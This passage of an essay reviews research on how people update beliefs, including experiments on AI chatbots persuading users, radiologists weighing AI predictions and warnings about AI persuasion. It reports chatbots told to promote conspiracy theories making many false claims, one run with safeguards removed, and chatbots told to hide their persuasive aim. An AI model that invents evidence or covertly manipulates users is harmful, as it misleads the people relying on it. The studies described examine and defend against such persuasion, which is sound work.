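Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had some people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a 14.5% flat income tax, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 online workers, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 and 0.29 points respectively. Ten days later, Republicans in the online sample retained 80% of the effect and Democrats 58%, while the professionals retained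 less than half.

Democrats moved towards a Republican senator's proposal, which is strong evidence against backfire in this case. The evidence that the two parties respond equally is weaker, because Republicans in the online sample moved twice as far as Democrats. That difference of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The article also widened the gap between the parties, which was already more than a point.

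Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, that it does not move any group's views in the opposite direction from the one it supports. Coppock accepts that some experiments contradict the strong form but considers the differences too small to matter much politically. The evidence for the weak form is much better. A forecaster estimating the effect on each party should not assume that the effects are the same size.

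Coppock also limits the hypothesis to facts and arguments, excluding group cues, which are messages about who supports what. For example, learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises Republicans' support for it and lowers Democrats' support.

### Can parallel movement produce agreement?

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists debated the book online. Diana Mutz asked how people could ever reach consensus if their views always move in parallel.

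Arguments that move both parties equally can produce majority support for a policy in each without bringing the parties closer together. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and good arguments raise support by 25 points in both parties. Support is then 95% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans, but the gap is still 40 points. Whether the arguments produced agreement depends on whether agreement means a majority in both parties or a smaller gap between them.

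Beliefs about facts can converge completely. In the earlier example of ten favourable messages, Bayesians who started at 0.2 and 0.8 ended only 0.06 apart, because both were approaching certainty. In an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) describes a dispute over whether a lack of convergence shows bias. Larry Bartels argued that it does, since Bayesians who interpret evidence in the same way should agree after seeing enough of it. John Bullock showed that this holds only if what they are judging stays the same, and a political party's performance may change.

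Andrew Little pointed out that people in these experiments see the same information, while people outside them often see different information, so their views could diverge even if everyone responded to each message identically. John Sides objected that most real political messages come with group cues, and that many trends in American opinion are not parallel. He also asked whether one party moving two or three times as far as the other still counts as persuasion in parallel, or reflects motivated reasoning that holds one side back.

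Group cues make it hard to interpret how opinion changed after the 2018 Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) cites polls on whether people believed Kavanaugh or Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of assault. Before the hearing, 42% were unsure. Afterwards only 22% were, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The public could watch the same testimony, but people also heard their own side's politicians and commentators interpret it, and the polls can't separate the effect of the testimony from the effect of those interpretations.

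These objections limit what the experiments can predict, though they do not undermine the finding that arguments rarely backfire. The results should apply better to a chatbot that gives everyone the same argument than to a chatbot that cites party leaders or a feed that shows each side different news.

### Three claims under one name

Researchers use "biased assimilation" and "confirmation bias" for several different habits. Nickerson (1998) notes in *Confirmation Bias* that "confirmation bias" covers both how people seek evidence and how they interpret it. It helps to separate three claims: that people judge evidence that suits them to be better, that they change their beliefs more in response to it, and that they choose sources that suit them. Only the second is an update rule.

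There is good evidence that people judge evidence to be better when it supports their views. Both death-penalty experiments found this. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found much the same when students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action.

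But people can dislike an argument and still move towards it, as in Velez and Liu's experiments. Coppock gives the example of an uncle who argues for tighter border security at a family dinner. His progressive relative's liking for him falls from 90 to 8 out of 100, but her support for more border spending rises from 20 to 25.

Taber and Lodge also found that students tended to choose arguments from sources that shared their views. The students could pick from the Republican Party, the Democratic Party, the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns. The finding is convincing, but a choice among four labelled sources in a laboratory is weak evidence of how strongly people filter real news, or which chatbot they would use.

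Taber and Lodge also argued that these habits make attitudes more extreme. Coppock objects that the students had chosen what to read. If supporters of gun control mostly read arguments for it, they could become stronger supporters without updating in a biased way. David Redlawsk and colleagues later randomly assigned how much unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had little effect, and larger amounts moved people's views in the direction of the information.

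There is only weak evidence that arguments change people's beliefs more when they suit them. A fair test has to show people on both sides arguments for and against a position. In Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage experiment, videos in favour of an increase raised Democrats' preferred wage by $1.51, and videos against one lowered it by $1.38. The same videos raised Republicans' preferred wage by $0.80 and lowered it by $1.05. Each party moved slightly further after the videos that suited its usual position, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

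The death-penalty experiment supported biased assimilation even less. On a seven-point scale, each study that found deterrence raised conservatives' belief in it by 0.11 points, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.50. Among liberals, the rise was 0.30 and the fall was 0.18. Conservatives are more likely to favour the death penalty, so both groups seem to have moved more in response to studies that went against their views. The estimates are imprecise, particularly for the 121 conservatives, and they cannot rule out a modest bias.

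### Why moving further does not prove bias

Even if people who already agree with a message do move further after reading it, they may not be giving it more weight. Suppose opponents of a claim give it a probability of 0.05, supporters give it 0.60, and both groups read a message in favour with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If both groups give the message full weight under Bayes' rule, the opponents' probability rises by about 2 percentage points and the supporters' by about 9, which makes the supporters seem biased.

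If the opponents were mild and the supporters nearly certain, the opponents would move further, and researchers might conclude that evidence is more persuasive when it doesn't suit people. They can remove this distortion by comparing changes in log-odds, but only if they measure belief as a probability. The difference between 5 and 6 on an agreement scale doesn't correspond to a fixed change in log-odds.

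There are other explanations that don't involve bias. Mutz notes that a message may contain new information for some people and not for others, or address a part of the policy that only some of them care about. In the flat-tax experiment, Republicans may also have trusted Senator Paul more, and someone who gives more weight to a source she trusts is following Bayes' rule.

### Two Bayesians who move apart

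*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that differences in background belief can even lead two Bayesians to update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, Alice will become more confident that Smith is the stronger player, and Bob will become more confident that Jones is.

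Jern and colleagues apply this idea to the death penalty. Alice thinks there is a 0.8 probability that executions deter murder, but only a 0.2 probability that most experts believe this. Bob's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Both think that researchers' results are influenced by what experts expect as well as by the truth. If the experts are right, a study gets the right answer with probability 0.9. If they are wrong, the bias toward their view offsets the influence of the truth, and the study is equally likely to find either result.

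Alice and Bob then read one study that finds deterrence and one that does not. The probability of these two results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, if the experts are right, and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, if they are wrong. The conflicting results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong.

For Alice, that supports deterrence. If executions deter murder, she thinks the experts are probably wrong, and the probability of the two results is

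0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218

If executions do not deter murder, she thinks the experts are probably right, and the probability is

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

The likelihood ratio is 0.218 / 0.122, or about 1.8, so her belief rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob thinks the experts believe in deterrence, so he counts their being wrong as evidence against it, and his belief falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

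An experimenter who showed Alice and Bob only one of the studies would observe perfectly parallel updating instead of the polarisation that appears when they read both. If they read only the study that found deterrence, Alice rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and Bob from 0.20 to 0.33, a gain of 13 points each. If they read only the other study, each falls by 13 points.

This kind of polarisation can happen only if the evidence also depends on some factor besides the claim, such as the experts' opinion, and people disagree about that factor. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to structures that allow polarisation, between 5% and 12% of cases polarised. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that people can evaluate evidence without bias and still polarise.

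Jern and colleagues do not claim that the 1979 students reasoned like Alice and Bob. The students may have polarised very little, if their apparent polarisation came from asking them to report how their own views had changed. But the Alice and Bob example shows that even well-measured polarisation would not prove that people were reasoning badly.

### Motive or distrust?

Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. It is a common explanation for biased assimilation, but distrust of a source can produce the same behaviour.

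In the earlier example of biased assimilation, a woman who started at 0.20 gave an opposing message a quarter of its proper weight and rose only to 0.22. A wish to keep her view could explain this, but so could doubt about the source. She might have no such motive but think there is only a one-in-four chance that the source knows anything about the subject, and that an ignorant source would be equally likely to send the message whether or not the claim were true. Her likelihood ratio would then be about 1.1, and Bayes' rule would also take her to about 0.22.

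Biased ratings of studies are also not proof that people want to reach a particular answer. Coppock describes a climate sceptic who thinks that good studies almost never find evidence of climate change and that bad ones usually do. Using Bayes' rule, this sceptic gives a study that calls climate change a hoax a 51% chance of being good, and one that confirms climate change a chance of about 0.05%. The difference follows from the sceptic's starting assumptions, which are badly wrong.

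The psychologist Ziva Kunda acknowledged this problem in a 1990 defence of motivated reasoning. Experimenters can choose what people read and record what they believe afterwards, but they cannot directly set people's motives or likelihood ratios. Paying people for correct answers makes their answers more accurate, perhaps because it weakens their motives or perhaps just because they try harder. James Druckman, another of Coppock's critics, adds that the experiments behind parallel updating neither measured nor manipulated motives, so they cannot show that motivated reasoning never occurs.

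The distinction matters for AI because the two explanations predict different effects from a source that both sides trust. If people resist opposing evidence because they distrust its source, a trusted source should shift opponents' beliefs about as easily as supporters', after accounting for their initial beliefs, but trust should help much less if they resist because they want to keep their view.

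Freeborn and colleagues describe how disagreement about a source carries over into disagreement about a claim. Suppose two people both think the claim has a probability of 0.8 if the source is reliable and 0.3 if it is not. If one gives the source a 0.9 chance of being reliable and the other gives it 0.3, their probabilities for the claim will be 0.75 and 0.45, a difference of 0.30. Persuaders might therefore do better by establishing trust before presenting more evidence.

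Freeborn and colleagues checked this account against 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed, and direct challenges were less likely to. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a language model labelled the replies, the strategies were not randomly assigned, and people may simply respond better to politeness.

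### Congenial and uncongenial arguments from AI

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to try to move people away from their views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on political topics in schools (1,819 participants). One group read a generic message, a second read a message tailored to their background and opinions, and a third had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people find reasons to change their minds and introduced no arguments of its own. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

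Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailoring and conversation had no clear advantage over the generic message, although the experiments could have detected differences of about two points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

That result is modest evidence against motivated reasoning as the main obstacle to persuasion. Therapists developed motivational interviewing partly to avoid making people defensive, so it should have worked especially well if defensiveness were the problem. But the interview gave people no new information, which alone could explain why its effect was weak.

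Everyone with an initial view received arguments against it, so the experiments cannot show whether arguments for it would have moved people further. They do rule out an extreme bias in which people give opposing arguments no weight.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closer to the comparison needed to test for biased assimilation. 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy with GPT-4, which the researchers randomly instructed to strengthen the person's stated view, weaken it, or talk about something non-political. Conversations meant to weaken views made people less confident in them, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. The researchers found no sign that conversations meant to strengthen views did so.

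If people gave more weight to arguments that suit them, the strengthening conversations should have had the larger effect, but someone who is already confident has little room to become more so. Suppose she holds her view with probability 0.90, and that at full weight the model's arguments for it would multiply her odds by 4 and its arguments against it would divide them by 4. The table shows how far she moves if she gives the opposing arguments less than full weight.

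| Weight on opposing arguments | Change after supporting arguments | Change after opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +7 points | −21 points |
| Half | +7 points | −8 points |
| A quarter | +7 points | −4 points |

An opposing argument lowers an unbiased person's confidence three times as much as an equally strong supporting argument raises it. Even someone who gives opposing arguments half their proper weight moves slightly further after them than after supporting ones. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong bias, such as a weight of a quarter, but the ceiling on confidence could hide a moderate one. Participants' confidence ratings also may not behave like probabilities.

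Familiarity with the arguments could have the same effect as a ceiling. People have often heard the main arguments for their own side, so a chatbot's arguments for that side may give them little new evidence, while its opposing arguments are more likely to be new. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, where people started out unsure, the chatbot could move belief in either direction, so it is unlikely that AI arguments can only weaken beliefs.

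## How close do people come to Bayesian updating when the source is an AI?

To update on a message using Bayes' rule, a person needs to know the message's likelihood ratio. Laboratory researchers can fix this ratio and tell participants what it is, but chatbot users have to guess it. A user who ends up with a strange belief may therefore have reasoned badly or misjudged the source.

### When people know how reliable the evidence is

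In a standard laboratory test, a researcher describes two bags of balls, one with 70% red balls and the other with 30%. The researcher secretly picks a bag at random, draws a red ball and asks how likely it is that the ball came from the mostly red bag. The likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3, so the Bayesian answer is 0.70.

The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed decades of such experiments in 2019 and found that people usually infer too little from the evidence, which means β is below 1 in Grether's rule. With β at 0.5, a participant would answer 0.60. Benjamin also found base-rate neglect (α below 1).

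Base-rate neglect can hide underreaction. Suppose the researcher picks the mostly red bag only one time in ten and says so. After a red ball, a Bayesian raises her probability for that bag from 0.10 to 0.21. Someone with both exponents at 0.5 raises hers to 0.34. She infers too little from the ball, but she moves about twice as far as the Bayesian because she also gives too little weight to how rarely the mostly red bag is picked.

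Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler reported in 2025 that people underreact to strong evidence but overreact to weak evidence. If the bags were 51% and 49% red, drawing a red ball should raise the probability of the 51% bag from 0.5 to only 0.51, but people tend to raise it further. This is plausibly because they have only a rough sense of how strong evidence is, so they treat weak and strong evidence as more alike than they are.

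### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

People who get advice from an AI rarely know how often it is right. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how they respond in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the messages a person receives). Each of 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, and the participant could revise the estimate. Accurate estimates improved the chance of a $6 bonus.

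The researchers told half the participants nothing about the assistant. They told the other half that it was right about 76% of the time, correctly identifying about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. In 98.1% of them, participants moved towards the advice or stayed where they were, but mostly they stayed, leaving their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of all pairs. When they did change it, they moved towards the advice about nine times in ten.

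How much participants changed their estimates depended heavily on their starting beliefs. When they were almost sure that someone was under 21 and the assistant disagreed, their average estimate of the probability that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who leaned only slightly towards under 21 moved about 8 points after the same advice. Those who were already confident that the person was over 21 moved less than a point when the assistant agreed.

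Bayes' rule predicts almost the opposite. The assistant said "more likely over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.75. Multiplying very small odds by 2.75 still leaves small odds, so a person who starts at 0.025 should rise only to 0.066. Someone who starts near 0.5 should move the most.

Kovach and colleagues compared three kinds of rule. One, which they call quasi-Bayesian, adds a constant to Grether's rule to let people lean towards one answer. Across all the data, the best fit had α at 0.78, β at 0.51 and a slight lean towards "over 21".

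The **contraction rule** dispenses with likelihood ratios. A person mixes her prior with a fixed belief that she thinks represents the advice:

new belief = weight × prior + (1 − weight) × representative belief

For "more likely over 21", the fitted representative belief was 0.85 and the weight on the prior was 0.70.

Under the **inertial rule**, a person changes her belief only if it doesn't fit the advice. "More likely over 21" fits any probability of 0.5 or above, so someone at 0.95 stays there. Someone at 0.025 mixes her prior with 0.5, the nearest belief that fits. The fitted weight on the prior was 0.44. In a more flexible version, the threshold can be higher than 0.5. The fitted threshold for "over 21" was 0.68, with a weight of 0.59 on the prior.

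The table shows how many percentage points each rule shifts three people's beliefs when the assistant says "more likely over 21". The last row gives the average changes for participants who started at 0.10 or below, between 0.40 and 0.50, and at 0.90 or above.

| Rule | Starts at 0.025 | Starts at 0.45 | Starts at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | +4 | +24 | +3 |
| Quasi-Bayesian, fitted | +7 | +17 | 0 |
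| Contraction | +25 | +12 | −3 |
| Inertial | +27 | +3 | 0 |
| Inertial, flexible threshold | +27 | +9 | 0 |
| What participants did | +29 | +8 | less than 1 |

Base-rate neglect could explain the large jump by itself. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, Grether's rule takes a person from 0.025 to 0.31. But the same exponents would also move someone who starts at 0.45 by 26 points, three times as far as participants moved. No single pair of exponents fits both groups well.

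These participants overreacted to the advice when they started near zero and underreacted when they started near the middle, so neither term describes them in general. The advice had a likelihood ratio of 2.75 in both cases. A Bayesian would make the average move from 0.025 to 0.318 if the ratio were about 18, and the 8-point move near the middle if it were about 1.4.

The quasi-Bayesian rule captured 42% of the variation in average beliefs that any rule could have predicted. The contraction and inertial rules each captured 91%, and the flexible inertial rule captured 95%. The basic inertial rule reached 91% with only one adjustable number.

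Individuals varied more than these averages suggest. Kovach and colleagues fitted the quasi-Bayesian and flexible inertial rules to each participant and estimated that about a third were closer to the quasi-Bayesian rule. An average rise of 29 points could also occur if many people ignored the assistant and a few abandoned their first impression. The inertial rule therefore summarizes the group well, but it may not describe how any individual updated their beliefs.

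Whether a Bayesian could have behaved like this depends partly on the assumption behind the likelihood ratio of 2.75, that the assistant's advice is independent of what the participant saw in the photograph once the person's true age group is fixed. If a participant thinks the assistant makes mistakes on the same faces as she does, the right ratio changes from face to face. Kovach and colleagues point out that, without a restriction of this kind, Bayes' rule can explain a move between any two beliefs short of certainty. Under Bayes' rule, someone at exactly 0 or 1 still can't move at all, but participants often moved a long way from the extremes.

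A participant who quickly drags a slider to 0 may only mean "very unlikely". Kovach and colleagues allowed for this by treating the most extreme answers as less extreme beliefs, but the quasi-Bayesian rule still fitted worse. The experiment is good evidence against using Grether's rule with fixed exponents for this kind of advice, but weaker evidence against Bayesian accounts in general.

Telling participants how accurate the assistant was did little to change their estimates of its accuracy, which averaged 68% with the information and 67% without it. People who thought the assistant was more accurate gave its advice more weight, and people who were confident in their own judgement gave it less.

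The large response to contradiction is also the opposite of what biased assimilation predicts. But few people care how old a stranger in a photograph is, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people respond to advice on abortion or immigration.

### Why AI advice did not help radiologists

Experts might do better at using advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI gave a probability for each condition, such as 0.30, instead of just naming the more likely answer. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

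The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their performance improved when the predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The radiologists' assessments did improve when they saw patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's rule and found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88. If an AI prediction had a likelihood ratio of 4, an undecided Bayesian would move from a probability of 0.50 to 0.80, but an undecided radiologist who gave it a weight of 0.26 would move only to 0.59.

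Underweighting the AI's prediction explains why radiologists gained so little from it, but not why they sometimes got worse. Someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Radiologists got worse because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on the same X-ray.

Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 0.50. The AI examines the same image and gives 0.30. If the AI usually gives a higher figure for patients she rates at 0.50, its prediction is a reason to lower her estimate. But she might instead compare 0.30 with the 5% base rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favor of the disease. If she treats this as fresh evidence, even at a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to 0.63, although she had already taken the shadow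 into account.

The real radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, they raised their probabilities on average, while a Bayesian with the same information would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it with a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Both explanations are consistent with the fitted weights, but they suggest different remedies. Training in probability would help if the reasoning was faulty, while radiologists who misunderstood the AI would need information about when its errors overlap with their own.

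Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive signs of a pattern from their own experiment, in which people changed their views more when confident AI advice contradicted an extreme view. The weight of 0.26 therefore does not mean that the radiologists resisted the AI's advice in every case.

### Do people discount bad evidence?

A chatbot told to persuade can invent evidence, unlike an AI that guesses ages or reads X-rays, whose errors are unintentional. A careful reader should therefore give the chatbot's evidence little weight. Costello and colleagues tested whether people do this in experiments that randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

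In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Their belief in the theory started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. About 27% of the chatbot's checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of its claims against them. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in a second study.

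Large changes in belief were more common when the arguments favored the truth. In the first study, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

The third study added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. The rise was smaller partly because the chatbot did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief in those conversations fell by 14 points.

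Even when the chatbot argued for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the same model without the truth instruction. So people responded to the evidence the chatbot could offer, and true claims gave less support to false theories. But people were poor at telling whether the evidence was real, which fits the wider finding that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones. The chatbot could also mislead without lying, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

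In a fourth study, which tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The fact-check rated 41% of Claude's claims false, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

Features other than accuracy can make a chatbot's evidence look good. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI answers in an experiment with 304 people. Answers that combined detail (more facts, statistics and citations) with moderate confidence changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides.

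Wu and colleagues found that participants who moved against the AI's position had often misunderstood which side the AI was on. Researchers who don't ask participants what they think the message said could mistake this misunderstanding for backfire.

### Bad reasoning or misplaced trust?

In the conspiracy experiments, people moved towards false claims as readily as away from them. This is consistent with Bayesian updating, because they may have reasoned correctly but trusted the chatbot too much.

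Suppose a woman puts the probability of a theory at 0.55 and thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot is honest. She expects an honest chatbot to argue for the theory with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. She expects a chatbot following someone's instructions to argue for it half the time, whether or not it is true. She should therefore expect to hear arguments for the theory with probability 0.65 if it is true and 0.35 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so hearing them raises her belief to 0.69.

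That is a rise of 14 points, close to what Costello and colleagues observed, and she followed Bayes' rule exactly. Her mistake was to give the chatbot an even chance of being honest when a random draw had decided which side it would take. A Bayesian who knew about the draw would have ignored which side the chatbot took and weighed only its evidence, allowing for the chance that the chatbot had made it up.

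The corrections in the experiment fit this account. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief in the theory then fell 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. A Bayesian who learns that a source was deceptive should stop giving weight to what it said, and the rebuttal gives her further reason to doubt the theory.

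However, people who heard only arguments against a theory ended 12 points below where they started, a bigger net drop than in the corrected group. The false evidence may still have influenced the corrected participants to some extent. They may also have become warier of the AI correcting them, or the correction may have been a weaker argument because it addressed only specific false claims. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or show how much of the fall came from learning about the deception and how much from the rebuttal.

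Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, as a trust account would predict. This is only a correlation, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The effect of the conversations on trust is less clear. In the first study, trust in AI rose more after arguments for a theory than after arguments against it, but the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies suggests the opposite.

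### Warnings and disclosures

A better test is to change what people believe about the source while keeping the chatbot the same. If a warning led the woman in the example to lower her probability that the chatbot was honest from a half to a quarter, the chatbot's arguments would raise her belief by 7 points instead of 14. If people never consider the source's motives, the warning should have no effect.

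*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot that tried to change their view. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48%.

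The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than measured. The chatbot argued against the participant's first answer unless that answer was near the middle, so regression to the mean would have produced some of the movement in the unwarned group, and a warning can't reduce that part.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the side becomes obvious within a message or two. The warnings also didn't significantly reduce trust in AI in general. People seem to have become more suspicious of the conversation they were having without deciding that chatbots are unreliable.

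*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) separated knowing that a source is an AI from knowing what it has been instructed to do. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. One group saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Another saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular policy and hide its aim. A control group saw neither.

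| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group, including the control group, knew this afterwards. The result is relevant to the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

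People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not clearly angrier. In this experiment, the disclosure also appeared to protect supporters and opponents of a policy about equally. If opponents had mainly wanted an excuse to keep their view, the disclosure should have protected them more. This is modest evidence that people were adjusting their trust in the source and not just defending a position.

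The remaining 6.3 points may not be an error. People can learn from the documents a lawyer produces even when they know she is paid to take one side. Whether these participants moved too far depends on how good the chatbot's evidence was, which the experiment did not measure.

Both experiments measured political attitudes, so they don't show that a warning would protect people from false factual claims. A warning could also make people less willing to accept accurate corrections, because someone who cannot tell good evidence from bad has to discount both. Neither experiment tested whether warned participants could still recognise good evidence.

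### Learning about an AI from experience

Outside experiments, users rarely see a chatbot's instructions, but they see some of its successes and mistakes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how quickly people learn from such successes and mistakes in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time at grammar, 60% at travel planning and 90% at answering questions about images. Participants completed ten rounds of each task, and after each round they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

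Participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Bayesian would. Suppose a user puts the AI's accuracy at 60% and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen eight answers. One correct answer should raise her estimate to about 64%, but if she updated as participants did, it would rise only to about 62%. The exact fraction is uncertain because the researchers based the Bayesian benchmark on people's predictions of how they would revise their estimates after one correct or incorrect answer.

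Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they thought it was at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because in their experiment the AI's success at one task didn't predict its success at another. Participants didn't know that, and they could reasonably expect some overlap in a single system's abilities. The habit is riskier when people are judging whether a chatbot is honest, since a model that plans holidays well may still be following instructions to argue for one side of a political issue.

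## Does influence build up, level off or fade with repeated exposure?

Most experiments on AI persuasion stop after one conversation, but people return to the same chatbots for months. There is now some evidence on how much each further message changes beliefs and how long the change lasts. Much of it comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

### Satiation, tiring of a source and decay

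Satiation and decay can both make influence level off. Influence can also level off when a person tires of a source and skims whatever it sends, so that she barely takes in even its new arguments.

Suppose a campaign sends a woman the same argument once a month, and the first message raises her support for a policy by 10 points. Under satiation, each message adds half as much as the last. If she is instead tiring of the source, she gives each message half as much attention as the last, and her support rises by the same amounts as under satiation. Under decay, every message adds a full 10 points, but she loses 60% of her total gain each month.

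| | Total gain after 1, 2, 3 and 4 messages | Gain left a month after the fourth | Added by a new argument from the same source | Added by the same argument from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 18.8 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Tiring of the source | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Decay | 10, 14, 15.6, 16.2 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |

A study that measured her support only after each message would find much the same curve in all three cases. The differences appear when the campaign stops or changes something. If the effect decays, the campaign has to keep sending messages just to maintain her support.

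Decay also makes the spacing of messages matter. If 60% of the effect fades each month, the total effect of monthly messages worth 10 points each levels off at about 17 points. Daily messages worth half a point each would level off at about the same height, because little of the effect fades from one day to the next. A chatbot that people use every day could therefore have a large effect through arguments too weak for a one-session experiment to detect, as long as people don't become satiated or tire of it.

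### Repeated advertisements and repeated claims

In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same recorded argument one, three or five times. Agreement rose between one hearing and three, then fell by the fifth, when listeners were thinking of more objections. Satiation alone can't explain the fall, because a message that had stopped having any effect would leave beliefs unchanged. In 2015 Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend pooled advertising experiments and found a similar peak, with attitudes to a brand most favourable after about ten exposures.

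Repetition can also make a statement seem truer without any argument, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 2021 Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them, but the second exposure raised ratings the most and each later one raised them less. Each participant rated statements they had seen different numbers of times, so this is good evidence that additional exposures have less and less effect on the same person.

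These results apply best to a program that repeats itself, such as the script in Moore and colleagues' simulations. People may take longer to tire of a chatbot than of a repeated advertisement, because a chatbot can answer an objection or move on to a new argument.

### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on how the amount of argument affects persuasion comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues of text conversations about British policies and charitable giving. It compared several AI models with four groups of people: ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

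The table shows how far each group moved agreement with a policy, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
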